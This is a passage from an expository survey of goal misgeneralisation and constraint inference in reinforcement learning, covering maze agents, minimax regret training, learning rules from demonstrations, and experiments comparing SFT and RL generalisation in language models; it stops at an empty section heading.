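In CoinRun, the researchers could guess the substitute goal only after seeing the agent pursue it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether we could predict such a goal from the agent's training. Their agents saw pictures of small random mazes, each containing an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The reward was 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross. Others trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. In some cases, the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

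This gave 298 agents. Brown and Young put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used every pair of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never been a goal in training. Each agent ran 100 times in each of the 276 resulting test environments, for about 8 million runs in total.

Nothing in the agents' training determined what they should do with two unfamiliar objects, so they could have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. An agent that preferred a ring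 to a plus and a plus to a diamond therefore usually preferred the ring to the diamond. This figure measures how consistent each agent's preferences were, but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them from its training.

Most of the pairs also have no correct choice. Each object appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs, so an agent trained only to reach that object would earn no reward for reaching either object in the other 253. Brown and Young therefore use the broader term "goal generalisation", which includes misgeneralisation. For most pairs, retraining the agent on the old reward would not help, because that reward doesn't distinguish between the two objects.

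Shape usually counted for more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross much preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of all. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, colour counted for more than shape. Their agent had learned to go to a yellow diagonal line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both experiments used image-processing networks and the same learning algorithm, so shape does not reliably outweigh colour even for agents of this kind.

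Agents also kept earlier goals after later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. This makes sense if the second set of mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds, because then the old preference never reduced the agent's reward. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already do well in the new mazes by heading for red objects.

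### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It simulates the agent's training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million.

The model describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten features, four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. It then gives the object a value

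$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $w$ contains the ten numbers that change during training, and $S$ is a fixed table that determines how strongly each feature affects learning. Reaching neither object has a value of 0, so an agent faced with objects $a$ and $b$ reaches $a$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

To simulate training on a goal $g$ with no distractor, the model raises the probability $p$ of reaching that goal by taking 100 small steps uphill on

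$$p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad p = \frac{e^{v_g}}{1+e^{v_g}}$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ measures how random the choice still is. Without this second term the value would go on rising for ever. The slope is

$$(1-\tau v_g)\,p(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi_g$$

so learning slows down as the goal's value approaches $1/\tau$ and stops there. The direction of every step depends only on the goal's own features. If there is a second stage, the model starts it with the values of $w$ left over from the first.

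If training runs until it stops, the value of any other object $\phi'$ changes by

$$\frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\phi_g^{\top} K \phi_g}\;\phi'^{\top} K \phi_g, \qquad K = SS^{\top}$$

where $v_g$ is the goal's value before the stage begins. The first factor is large when the agent doesn't yet value the goal and zero when it already values it fully. The second measures how similar the other object is to the goal, with more weight on the features that affect learning most.

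Suppose $1/\tau$ is 1.2, the strengths in $K$ are 8 for crosses, 4 for red and 2 for diamonds, and features don't otherwise affect one another. Training on a red cross from scratch has to add 1.2, split between the two features in proportion to their strengths, so cross gets 0.8 and red gets 0.4. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red is worth 0.8 before the second stage begins, so only 0.4 remains to be learned, and cross gets two-thirds of that.

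| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

Both agents whose training ended with red crosses value a red cross at 1.2, so a test with red crosses alone wouldn't distinguish them. Their choices differ when they are offered a red diamond and a blue cross. In runs where they reach one of the two, the agent trained only on red crosses chooses the blue cross 60% of the time, compared with 26% for the agent trained first on red diamonds.

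The real model has 57 adjustable numbers: the 55 entries of $S$, the constant $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$. Brown and Young fitted them to the choices of all the agents at once. The resulting strengths were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Red's strength is higher than diamond's, which accounts for the agent that trained on a red diamond and preferred red.

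From an agent's training history alone, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure was 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object, and this is probably the fairer one to compare with the 89.7% from scores fitted to each agent's own choices. Brown and Young measured these accuracies on the same data they used to fit the model, but its error was almost as low on training histories they had held out.

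A version of the model that used only the last goal scored 77.3%, compared with 87.7% for the full model. A version that used both goals but ignored their order scored 87.1%, so the order has less influence overall than the table might suggest. In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one goal, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. Its error was about half that of random guessing.

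The study covers one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with only one agent for each training history. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it couldn't represent an agent that liked red crosses and blue diamonds but disliked red diamonds and blue crosses. Still, the study shows that a substitute goal can be predictable if someone has already measured which features similar networks learn most easily.

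### Varying the training levels

When an agent learns a substitute goal because training never separated it from the intended one, the obvious remedy is to include situations that do. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent miss it far less often at test time, and doing so in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level but kept it within the last 20% of the level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

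Other tasks need more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable place to look.

The missing variety may be in whether a danger is present, rather than in where things are. In a grid world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Picking up a shield earns nothing. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always around and shields are useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long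 episodes. The reward had always given points for apples and never for shields, so the agent had the information it needed to tell the two goals apart. Training in episodes of 100 steps, which included some steps with no monsters left, solved the problem.

All of these remedies depended on researchers already knowing the substitute goal. A designer who had thought to move the coin during training would not have had the problem.

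### Searching for the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, try to find the informative levels without knowing the substitute goal. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 100, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always runs to the corner then scores about 0.99 on average. Training never finds the best policy exactly, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best score, it may well produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can end this way whenever the share of informative levels is no larger than the training's margin of error.

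Their remedy uses regret, another name for the shortfall from the best possible return in a level. Instead of maximising the average return, training looks for a policy whose worst regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\left[\max_{\pi'} J_\theta(\pi') - J_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. The agent that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 in most levels but 1 in a level with the cheese elsewhere, so an adversary that looks for high regret will keep choosing such levels until the agent learns to find the cheese. The proof is short. If the agent can see which level it is in, the best achievable worst-case regret is 0. Training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of this leaves a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however common that level turns out to be later.

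The experiments used three kinds of maze. With ordinary training on random levels, about 10% of the levels had to be informative for agents to learn the right goal in two of the mazes, and about 1% in the third. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods needed only 1%. The most advanced method made small changes to levels it had already found useful, and it had access to the best possible return in each level. Agents trained with it learned the right goal in all three mazes at every non-zero share tested, down to one informative level in 100,000.

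That method used a separate program, which designers won't usually have, to solve each maze and find the best possible return. Without this program, the algorithm used the highest return that any of its runs had achieved so far, which can be much too low. In a maze with keys and chests, where only opening a chest earns a reward, agents that train with many chests and few keys learn to hoard keys. High returns were rare in the informative levels of this maze, so the algorithm underestimated the agent's regret there, and level editing did worse than ordinary training.

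Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that some levels may have regret that no policy can remove, for instance because the agent can't see everything it needs to. The adversary then keeps choosing those levels, and the agent stops improving on all the others. Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement that lets the agent keep learning.

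Regret-based training also has no advantage over other methods if none of the training levels separates the two goals and the edits can't create one that does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that formalizes this point. If two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere, some highly capable agent will be optimal throughout training and still pursue the wrong goal afterwards. The lemma doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an agent.

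Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels that the search finds, though they acknowledge that designers may have got it wrong there. An adversary that searches for unusual levels could therefore train the agent on the worst parts of a flawed reward.

### Asking a person which goal was meant

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had a person choose the agent's goal in *CoinRun*. Their method first learns from the usual training levels, where the coin is always on the right. It then explores 50 levels with the coin in other places, without receiving any reward there, and looks for reward functions that fit the training levels equally well but assign different rewards in the new ones. It produced two, which amounted to "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person sees a typical high-scoring image for each and picks one. The agent then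 trains on the chosen reward in the new levels for 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with some jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| New method, maximising the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| New method, after a person has chosen | 71.7% |

The standard agent's 59.1% is little evidence that it learned to seek the coin, since a policy that ignores the coin does nearly as well, as the first row shows. The person's choice accounts for about half of the new method's lead over standard training. The rest didn't require a person, because an agent that is unsure which of two goals is right can often pursue both.

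The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new method's agents practised in levels with moved coins and the standard agent didn't. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent trained on the true reward would have done with the same practice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 28% comes from a poor estimate of the reward and how much from hard levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result difficult to check.

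The method gains a lot from a single human answer. It carries over an inferred reward, which the training levels leave as ambiguous as the standard agent's goal. But it can show two explicit candidate rewards to someone who knows what the task was for, which is much harder to do with a policy. It still has to offer that person the right candidate, which it can only generate after seeing levels in which the coin has moved.

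## Experiments on constraints: learning what must not be done

A goal such as "get the coin" or "reach the right-hand end" tells an agent what to achieve, but most real tasks also limit how the agent may achieve it. The delivery robot, for example, has to bring the parcel without knocking anyone over. A designer can write such a limit down, whereas a teacher who gives demonstrations conveys it only by never breaking it. Most of the things a teacher never does are not forbidden, so the agent has to work out which ones are.

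### A budget or a penalty

In the constrained problem, which Lazzati and Metelli use to keep a rule separate from the reward $r$, breaking the rule has a cost $c$ with a budget $\alpha$. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_P(\pi; r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_P(\pi; c) \le \alpha$$

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) calls a constraint hard if its budget is zero and soft if its budget is above zero.

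The alternative is to put a penalty in the reward, such as the delivery robot's penalty of 1 for leaving the right-hand aisle. With that penalty, the robot leaves the aisle anyway once keeping right takes more than ten extra steps. The table compares the penalty with a budget of zero in three new buildings.

| Extra steps in the right-hand aisle | Gain from breaking the rule | Robot with a penalty of 1 | Robot with a budget of zero |
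|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | Keeps right | Keeps right |
| 9 | 0.9 | Keeps right | Keeps right |
| 15 | 1.5 | Breaks the rule | Keeps right |

A designer who tested the penalty only in the first two buildings would see no problem. A penalty of 1,000 would be large enough for any real building, but it causes trouble when accidents happen. Suppose people bump the robot out of its aisle on 1% of trips, whatever it does. Its expected penalty is then 10 per trip, which is more than a delivery is worth, so it stays at the dock. A budget of zero would also keep it there. If each trip on which it leaves the aisle has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.02 would let it work, but it could then also break the rule on purpose on about 1% of trips.

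Many algorithms for the constrained problem do use a penalty, but they adjust it during training:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_P(\pi; r) - \lambda\left(J_P(\pi; c) - \alpha\right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. To keep the robot in its aisle, $\lambda$ has to reach 0.4 in the first building and 1.5 in the third. An agent that carries over the cost and the budget can find the right penalty for each new building, but only if it can practise or plan there.

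A cloned policy has no constraint budget to carry over to a new setting. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) notes that designers often leave the safety constraint out of cloning and rely on the policy to copy the expert accurately enough, even though any deviation in an unsafe direction risks violating the constraint.

### What an unconstrained teacher would have done

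The fact that a teacher never did something is informative only if we would have expected them to do it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. The learner knows the reward $R$ and assumes that, without any constraint, the teacher would produce a run $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

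where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all possible runs. This is the maximum entropy model, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also describes. It is the Boltzmann model of a teacher, applied to whole runs.

Now suppose that a rule forbids one cell of a grid. The rule removes every run that crosses the cell, so the remaining runs become more probable. If a share $p$ of unconstrained runs would have crossed it, each remaining run becomes $1/(1-p)$ times as probable. For $N$ demonstrations that all avoid the cell,

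$$\frac{P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{rule})}{P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{no rule})} = \left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{N}$$

Demonstrations reveal a constraint only where the teacher had some reason to break it. If a teacher with no rule against crossing a cell would cross it in 80% of runs, 20 demonstrations that avoid the cell are $5^{20}$ (about 95 trillion) times as probable with the rule as without it. If that teacher would cross it in only 1% of runs, the ratio is 1.2, so the same 20 demonstrations are almost no evidence of the rule. Reaching a ratio of 100 takes 3 demonstrations in the first case and 459 in the second.

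The result also depends on how careful we think the teacher is. In the delivery robot's first building, the right-hand aisle was better by 0.2 even without a rule. If $\beta$ is 20, an unconstrained teacher goes left in about 2% of runs, and 20 right turns favour a keep-right rule by a factor of only 1.4. If $\beta$ is 1, an unconstrained teacher goes left in 45% of runs, and the factor is about 157,000. A careful teacher with no rule would produce the same recordings almost as often as a careless teacher following the keep-right rule.

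The learner also needs a limit on which rules to consider. If any set of states could be forbidden, the best fit would be a rule against everything the teacher didn't happen to do. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one prohibition at a time, against a single cell, an action or a feature such as a colour. At each step it picks the prohibition that removes the most probability from runs the teacher never produced, without contradicting any demonstration. It stops when another prohibition would barely improve the fit.

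The algorithm was tested on 100 simulated demonstrations in a 9-by-9 grid, where the agent had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It correctly found prohibitions on a feature, an action and some cells. It missed a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent with that goal would rarely have made that move even without the rule.

In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry estimated the walkers' reward from earlier walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three others by mistake. It also assumes that nobody violates a constraint, so if even one volunteer had stepped on a forbidden cell, the algorithm could not have prohibited that cell.

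All of this assumes that the learner has the correct reward. If its reward counts only distance, it can't distinguish a teacher who avoids a cell because it is noisy from one who is obeying a rule. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so these methods generally take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. Most constraint inference therefore combines the two routes, with a written reward for the goal and demonstrations for the limits.

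### Trees and braking distances

Even with the right reward and plenty of demonstrations, a learner may infer a different constraint from the one the teacher had in mind. Suppose a driver must not hit a tree. A car 5 metres from the tree, heading for it at 10 metres per second, hasn't hit it yet but will if it can't stop or turn in time. Careful drivers never get into that state, so the demonstrations include neither that state nor collisions, and the learner has no reason to treat the two differently.

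Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference finds the states from which failure is inevitable rather than the states that count as failure. They tested this with two simulated vehicles that had to avoid the same round obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. The inferred forbidden region was larger for the vehicle with less control over its speed and steering.

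The inferred constraint therefore depends on the demonstrator's physical abilities. At 10 metres per second, a lorry that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, while a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs a little over 6. A car that used the lorry's constraint would keep about four times the distance it needs and might avoid a street it could drive down safely. Qadri and colleagues argue that a constraint learned from a machine agile enough to stop or turn almost at once avoids this problem, because a clumsier machine can combine it with a model of its own braking. They didn't train any agents to test these predictions about transfer. As a remedy, they suggest inferring a constraint from each of several different machines and keeping only the states that all of the constraints forbid.

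### New bodies, new goals and new objects

Anwar and colleagues did test transfer to a different body. Their simulated ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point, but it was not allowed to go more than 3 units backwards. This ant moves more easily backwards than forwards, so an unconstrained ant would have gone backwards, and demonstrations that avoided doing so gave evidence of the constraint. The researchers trained a network to recognise forbidden states, then used it to constrain two new agents: an ant with two disabled legs, and a simple point-shaped robot that earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10. Both agents, trained with the inferred constraint, did as well as experts that obeyed the true one.

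For comparison, the researchers also learned the constraint with a variant of GAIL, which had worked just as well on the original ant. The new agents that used this version never crossed the line, but they earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint, even though those agents' runs ended as soon as they broke it. The GAIL version evidently forbade far too much. A low violation rate alone is weak evidence that a learner has found the right constraint, because an agent that stands still also has no violations.

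The designers also helped somewhat. The point robot has no legs, so they retrained the constraint for it using only position. This choice removed most of the features that the constraint could wrongly have depended on.

The true constraint in that experiment was a single straight line. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) found that Anwar and colleagues' method did worse with irregular shapes and sometimes marked states visited in the demonstrations as forbidden. Peng and Billard's own method treats a state as suspect if a higher-scoring policy visits it and it lies far from every demonstration. The user decides how far, so the size of the region it marks as forbidden partly reflects that choice. In one task, a robot arm had to keep its hand away from tall cylinders. From ten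 demonstrations, the method correctly marked 94% of the forbidden space, and the resulting policy broke the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of steps. But only 48% of the space it marked was actually forbidden. Peng and Billard also took a constraint for avoiding four cups and reused it with new starting points and goals. The arm still avoided the cups, although they give no success rate.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) drops the assumption that the learner knows the task's reward. The method infers a single overall reward from the demonstrations, attributes as much of it as possible to the task, and treats the rest as the constraint. In the main simulation, the learner had to move an object on a tray to a goal without letting the object tilt by more than 15 degrees. It was trained on 32 demonstrations with a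 bar-shaped object, then tested with other objects in 6,000 environments, half of which also had new start and goal positions.

The method succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs, and when the object was new, it beat the next best method, that of Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72 percentage points. In a separate reaching task, the constraints that the other methods inferred correlated strongly with the task's reward, which suggests that they partly reflected where the teacher was going. A real robot arm that had learned with the bar also carried a T-shaped object.

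Jang and colleagues restricted the task's reward to depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so anything to do with tilt had to be part of the constraint. The demonstrations alone therefore didn't separate the task from the constraint. Listing the features that matter to the task is already part of specifying the constraint.

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) study rules that may sometimes be broken, such as a speed limit in an emergency. In their grids, the penalty is 4 for a straight step and 50 for breaking a constraint, so a violation is worthwhile only if it saves at least 13 straight steps. They inferred constraints from 50 demonstrations in one grid and transferred them to 50 new grids in which the coloured squares, forbidden cells, start and goal were in different places. A learner that started with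 the old constraints earned more reward and improved faster than one that started from scratch. However, both learners received 50 new demonstrations in each new grid, so we can't tell how well the old constraints would have worked alone.

Demonstrations of several tasks can reveal constraints that one task leaves hidden. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that must not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A robot making a sandwich might go near the plates in only 1% of runs, the uninformative case in the earlier calculation, but a robot clearing the table is near them constantly. Other tasks can also remove false prohibitions, because a state the teacher visits during any task can't be forbidden. Their algorithm trains the best policy it can for each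 task under the current constraint. It then changes the constraint to penalise whatever those policies do more than the teacher does, averaged over all the tasks, and repeats. Qadri and colleagues used this algorithm for their two vehicles, and they attribute its remaining errors to places the demonstrations hardly covered.

### Is a constraint just part of the reward?

Learning constraints may not need special methods. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary reward inference is enough. Standard constraint-learning methods learn a cost $c$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ as well as a policy, and *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the resulting three-level optimisation as inherently complex. But if the learner may choose a cost of any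 size, $\lambda c$ is just another possible cost, so the multiplier is unnecessary. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. In a set of simulated control tasks, the simpler method did as well as the earlier ones or better.

I think this is right about fitting the demonstrations, but it doesn't settle how well the cost transfers. A cost with its multiplier built in is a fixed penalty. Suppose the teacher keeps right even though this takes 4 extra steps. Any penalty above 0.4 explains the choice. If the learner learns a penalty of 0.7, it will break the rule in a building where keeping right takes 8 extra steps. To avoid this, the designer can learn the cost with the simpler method, then set a budget and let the algorithm find a new multiplier in each building. Hugessen and colleagues themselves say that adjusting the multiplier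 is generally important when the cost is fixed.

Those demonstrations also don't show exactly how much the teacher values the rule. A teacher who accepts a 4-step detour values keeping the rule at 0.4 or more. They might never break it, or they might break it to save 5 steps. Demonstrations with longer detours would raise the lower limit, but the upper limit would stay unknown unless the teacher broke the rule in a demonstration.

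The same gap appears when some constraints matter more than others. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, note that avoiding pedestrians is much more important than avoiding tree branches. A careful driver hits neither, so good driving alone doesn't show the difference. Their method also learns from bad runs. A person sorts the runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how far apart the groups are. The distances matter because the ranking would be the same whether the very bad runs were slightly or much more harmful than the bad ones. They report that this method recovers the severity of each constraint more accurately than earlier methods.

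### Taking away the reason

Anwar and colleagues introduce their method with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal. The lower bridge is quicker, but a lion is standing on it, so the expert uses the upper one. A learner that knows the reward can work out that it should avoid the lower bridge "for some unknown reason", but this lesson would no longer be reliable if the lion moved.

We can test what the learner has grasped by removing or moving the reason for the constraint and seeing whether the learner behaves differently. The table shows what three learners would do. In the last column, there is also a third bridge, slower than the lower bridge but quicker than the upper one.

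| What the agent learned | Lion on lower bridge | No lion | Lion on upper bridge | Lion on lower bridge, third bridge open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of using the upper bridge | Upper | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| Never use the lower bridge | Upper | Upper | Upper | Third |
| Never use a bridge with a lion on it | Upper | Lower | Lower | Third |

All three agents do the right thing in the original setting. Opening a third bridge that is safe and quicker shows which agent is acting from habit, because an agent with a constraint would switch to it. Moving the lion shows which agent's constraint is about a place. An agent that follows the rule "never use the lower bridge" will now go to the lion, whether it wrongly inferred that rule from demonstrations or a designer wrote it down.

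An agent with no constraint would also take the lower bridge once the lion had gone, so we have to check that the agent avoids the bridge while the lion is there. If a warning sign always stands next to the lion, we need to move the two separately, because the agent may have learned to avoid signs. The agent also mustn't practise in the changed setting before the test, or it could learn about the lion by trial and error. An agent that doesn't change its behaviour isn't always wrong. Most people, for example, want a driver to stop at a red light even when the road is empty. The experimenter therefore has to know whether the teacher meant the rule to hold when the usual reason for it is absent.

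None of the transfer experiments above removed the reason for the constraint. Anwar and colleagues changed the agent's body and goal but kept the forbidden line in place, and Jang and colleagues changed the object but kept the limit on tilting. Glazier and colleagues came closest when they moved the coloured squares, but the new demonstrations showed the learner how to handle them. Psychologists have run a version of this test with infants, varying whether an adult has a visible reason for doing something in an odd way.

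Scobee and Sastry's volunteers walked across the room both with and without the obstacle. Recording a teacher both with and without a hazard would also help a learner find out why the teacher avoids a route. If an unconstrained teacher would use the lower bridge 80% of the time, 20 runs that all avoid it are 95 trillion times as likely under a rule against that bridge as without one. But a single crossing after the lion has gone rules out an absolute prohibition. The learner then needs another explanation for the first 20 runs, and it can find the right one only if its inputs show whether the lion is there.

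## Experiments on language models: reasoning and rule-following

The learners in the constraint experiments had to infer a rule from the actions a teacher never took. A language model can read the rule in its instructions, so an experimenter can change the rule by editing a sentence and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

Developers train language models both by demonstration and by reward. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train a model to reproduce example responses, which is behavioural cloning on text. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own responses and learns from the scores a program gives them. "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", a paper from January 2025, started a continuing debate about which method transfers better, and its title became the debate's slogan.

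### A card game and a street map

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses two tasks. In the first, the model receives four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contains at least one of them. In the second task, the model follows written directions through the streets of New York. During training it names its turns by compass direction ("northeast"), and in the test it names them relative to the way it is facing ("slightly left"). In both tasks, the prompt always states the current rule.

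Chu and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, and gave it a round of SFT. They then trained one copy with more SFT on expert answers and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives each copy's accuracy under the changed rule.

| Task | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
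| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the percentage of single steps that match the expert's route. An agent that gets 91.8% of steps right would finish a ten-step route about 43% of the time if its errors were independent. With street images, neither method finished more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

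Changes in appearance had a similar effect. Training on black suits with RL raised the starting model's success rate on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training in New York, the success rate on routes in nine cities around the world rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT. That test had only 18 routes, of which the starting model completed 3, the RL model 14 and the SFT model 2.

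RL achieved this only after a first round of SFT. Without that round, every RL run in the card game failed, because the model rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to score. RL also failed to rescue a model that had been given far too much SFT and scored below 1% under the changed navigation rule. The experiment therefore compares SFT followed by RL with SFT followed by more SFT.

The two copies also practiced differently. In the card game, the RL copy could try each hand up to five times and got a message from the checking program after each failure, while the SFT examples contained one perfect answer each. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, RL gained 5.99 percentage points under the changed rule with ten attempts but only 0.48 with one. They also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the program's messages, and the model still got worse under the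 changed rule. They concluded that the fault lay in SFT itself and not in its data, although the examples still came from a single rule.

### The fake environment

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card-game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used SFT to teach two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to name the next move as up, down, left or right. They then changed the names, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and explained the new names in the prompt. The success rate fell to zero for both models, from 98% for Qwen and 92% for Llama.

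A score of zero could mean that the model could no longer solve the puzzle or that it was ignoring the new names. To find out which, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment", where the prompt gives the new names but the program accepts only the old ones. A model that follows its instructions should fail there. Qwen succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 90%, so both could still solve the puzzles but kept answering "up" and "down" regardless of the prompt.

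This resembles what happened to the CoinRun agent, except that here the model learned from demonstrations. The names of the moves never varied in training, just as the coin's position didn't, so the demonstrations fitted "use the names in the prompt" and "write up, down, left or right" equally well. Llama showed the same pattern in the card game, scoring 71% under the training rule, 0% when face cards counted as 5, and 68% in the fake environment. But Qwen scored 23% under that new rule and only 1% in the fake environment, so persistence with the old rule can't explain its losses.

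The obvious repair was to vary the instructions. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues picked four random words as names for the moves and gave their meanings in the prompt. In the card game, they trained with several values for the face cards. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with worked reasoning that led up to them. These are Qwen's success rates:

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, moves numbered | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, faces count as 5 | Cards, faces count as 11, 12, 13 |
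|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

The last column shows the test that Chu and colleagues used, in which face cards count as 11 to 13. Varied prompts made almost no difference on this test, although they largely fixed the failure on the simpler one, in which face cards count as 5. Values of 11 to 13 require sums that never came up in the training hands, and the worked reasoning helped with these, even with a fixed prompt. The original test therefore combined two difficulties, reading a new rule and doing harder arithmetic, which needed different fixes.

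SFT with both repairs beat RL in every column, but the comparison somewhat favours SFT. Lin and colleagues don't report how varied prompts would have affected RL. RL also did better in one test, with hands of five cards, where Llama succeeded 37% of the time with RL and 23% with the repaired SFT. For each method, Lin and colleagues picked the version of the model with the best average on these same tests, which raises all the scores.

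The worked reasoning also came from a model that they had first trained with RL on each task, keeping only its correct responses, so an explicit reward helped produce the demonstrations. In Sokoban, the reward also depended on the expert's moves. It was 1 for matching the expert's move and 0.1 for a wrong move in the right format. RL and SFT therefore used the same expert in Sokoban, but in different ways.

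### Longer training and better examples

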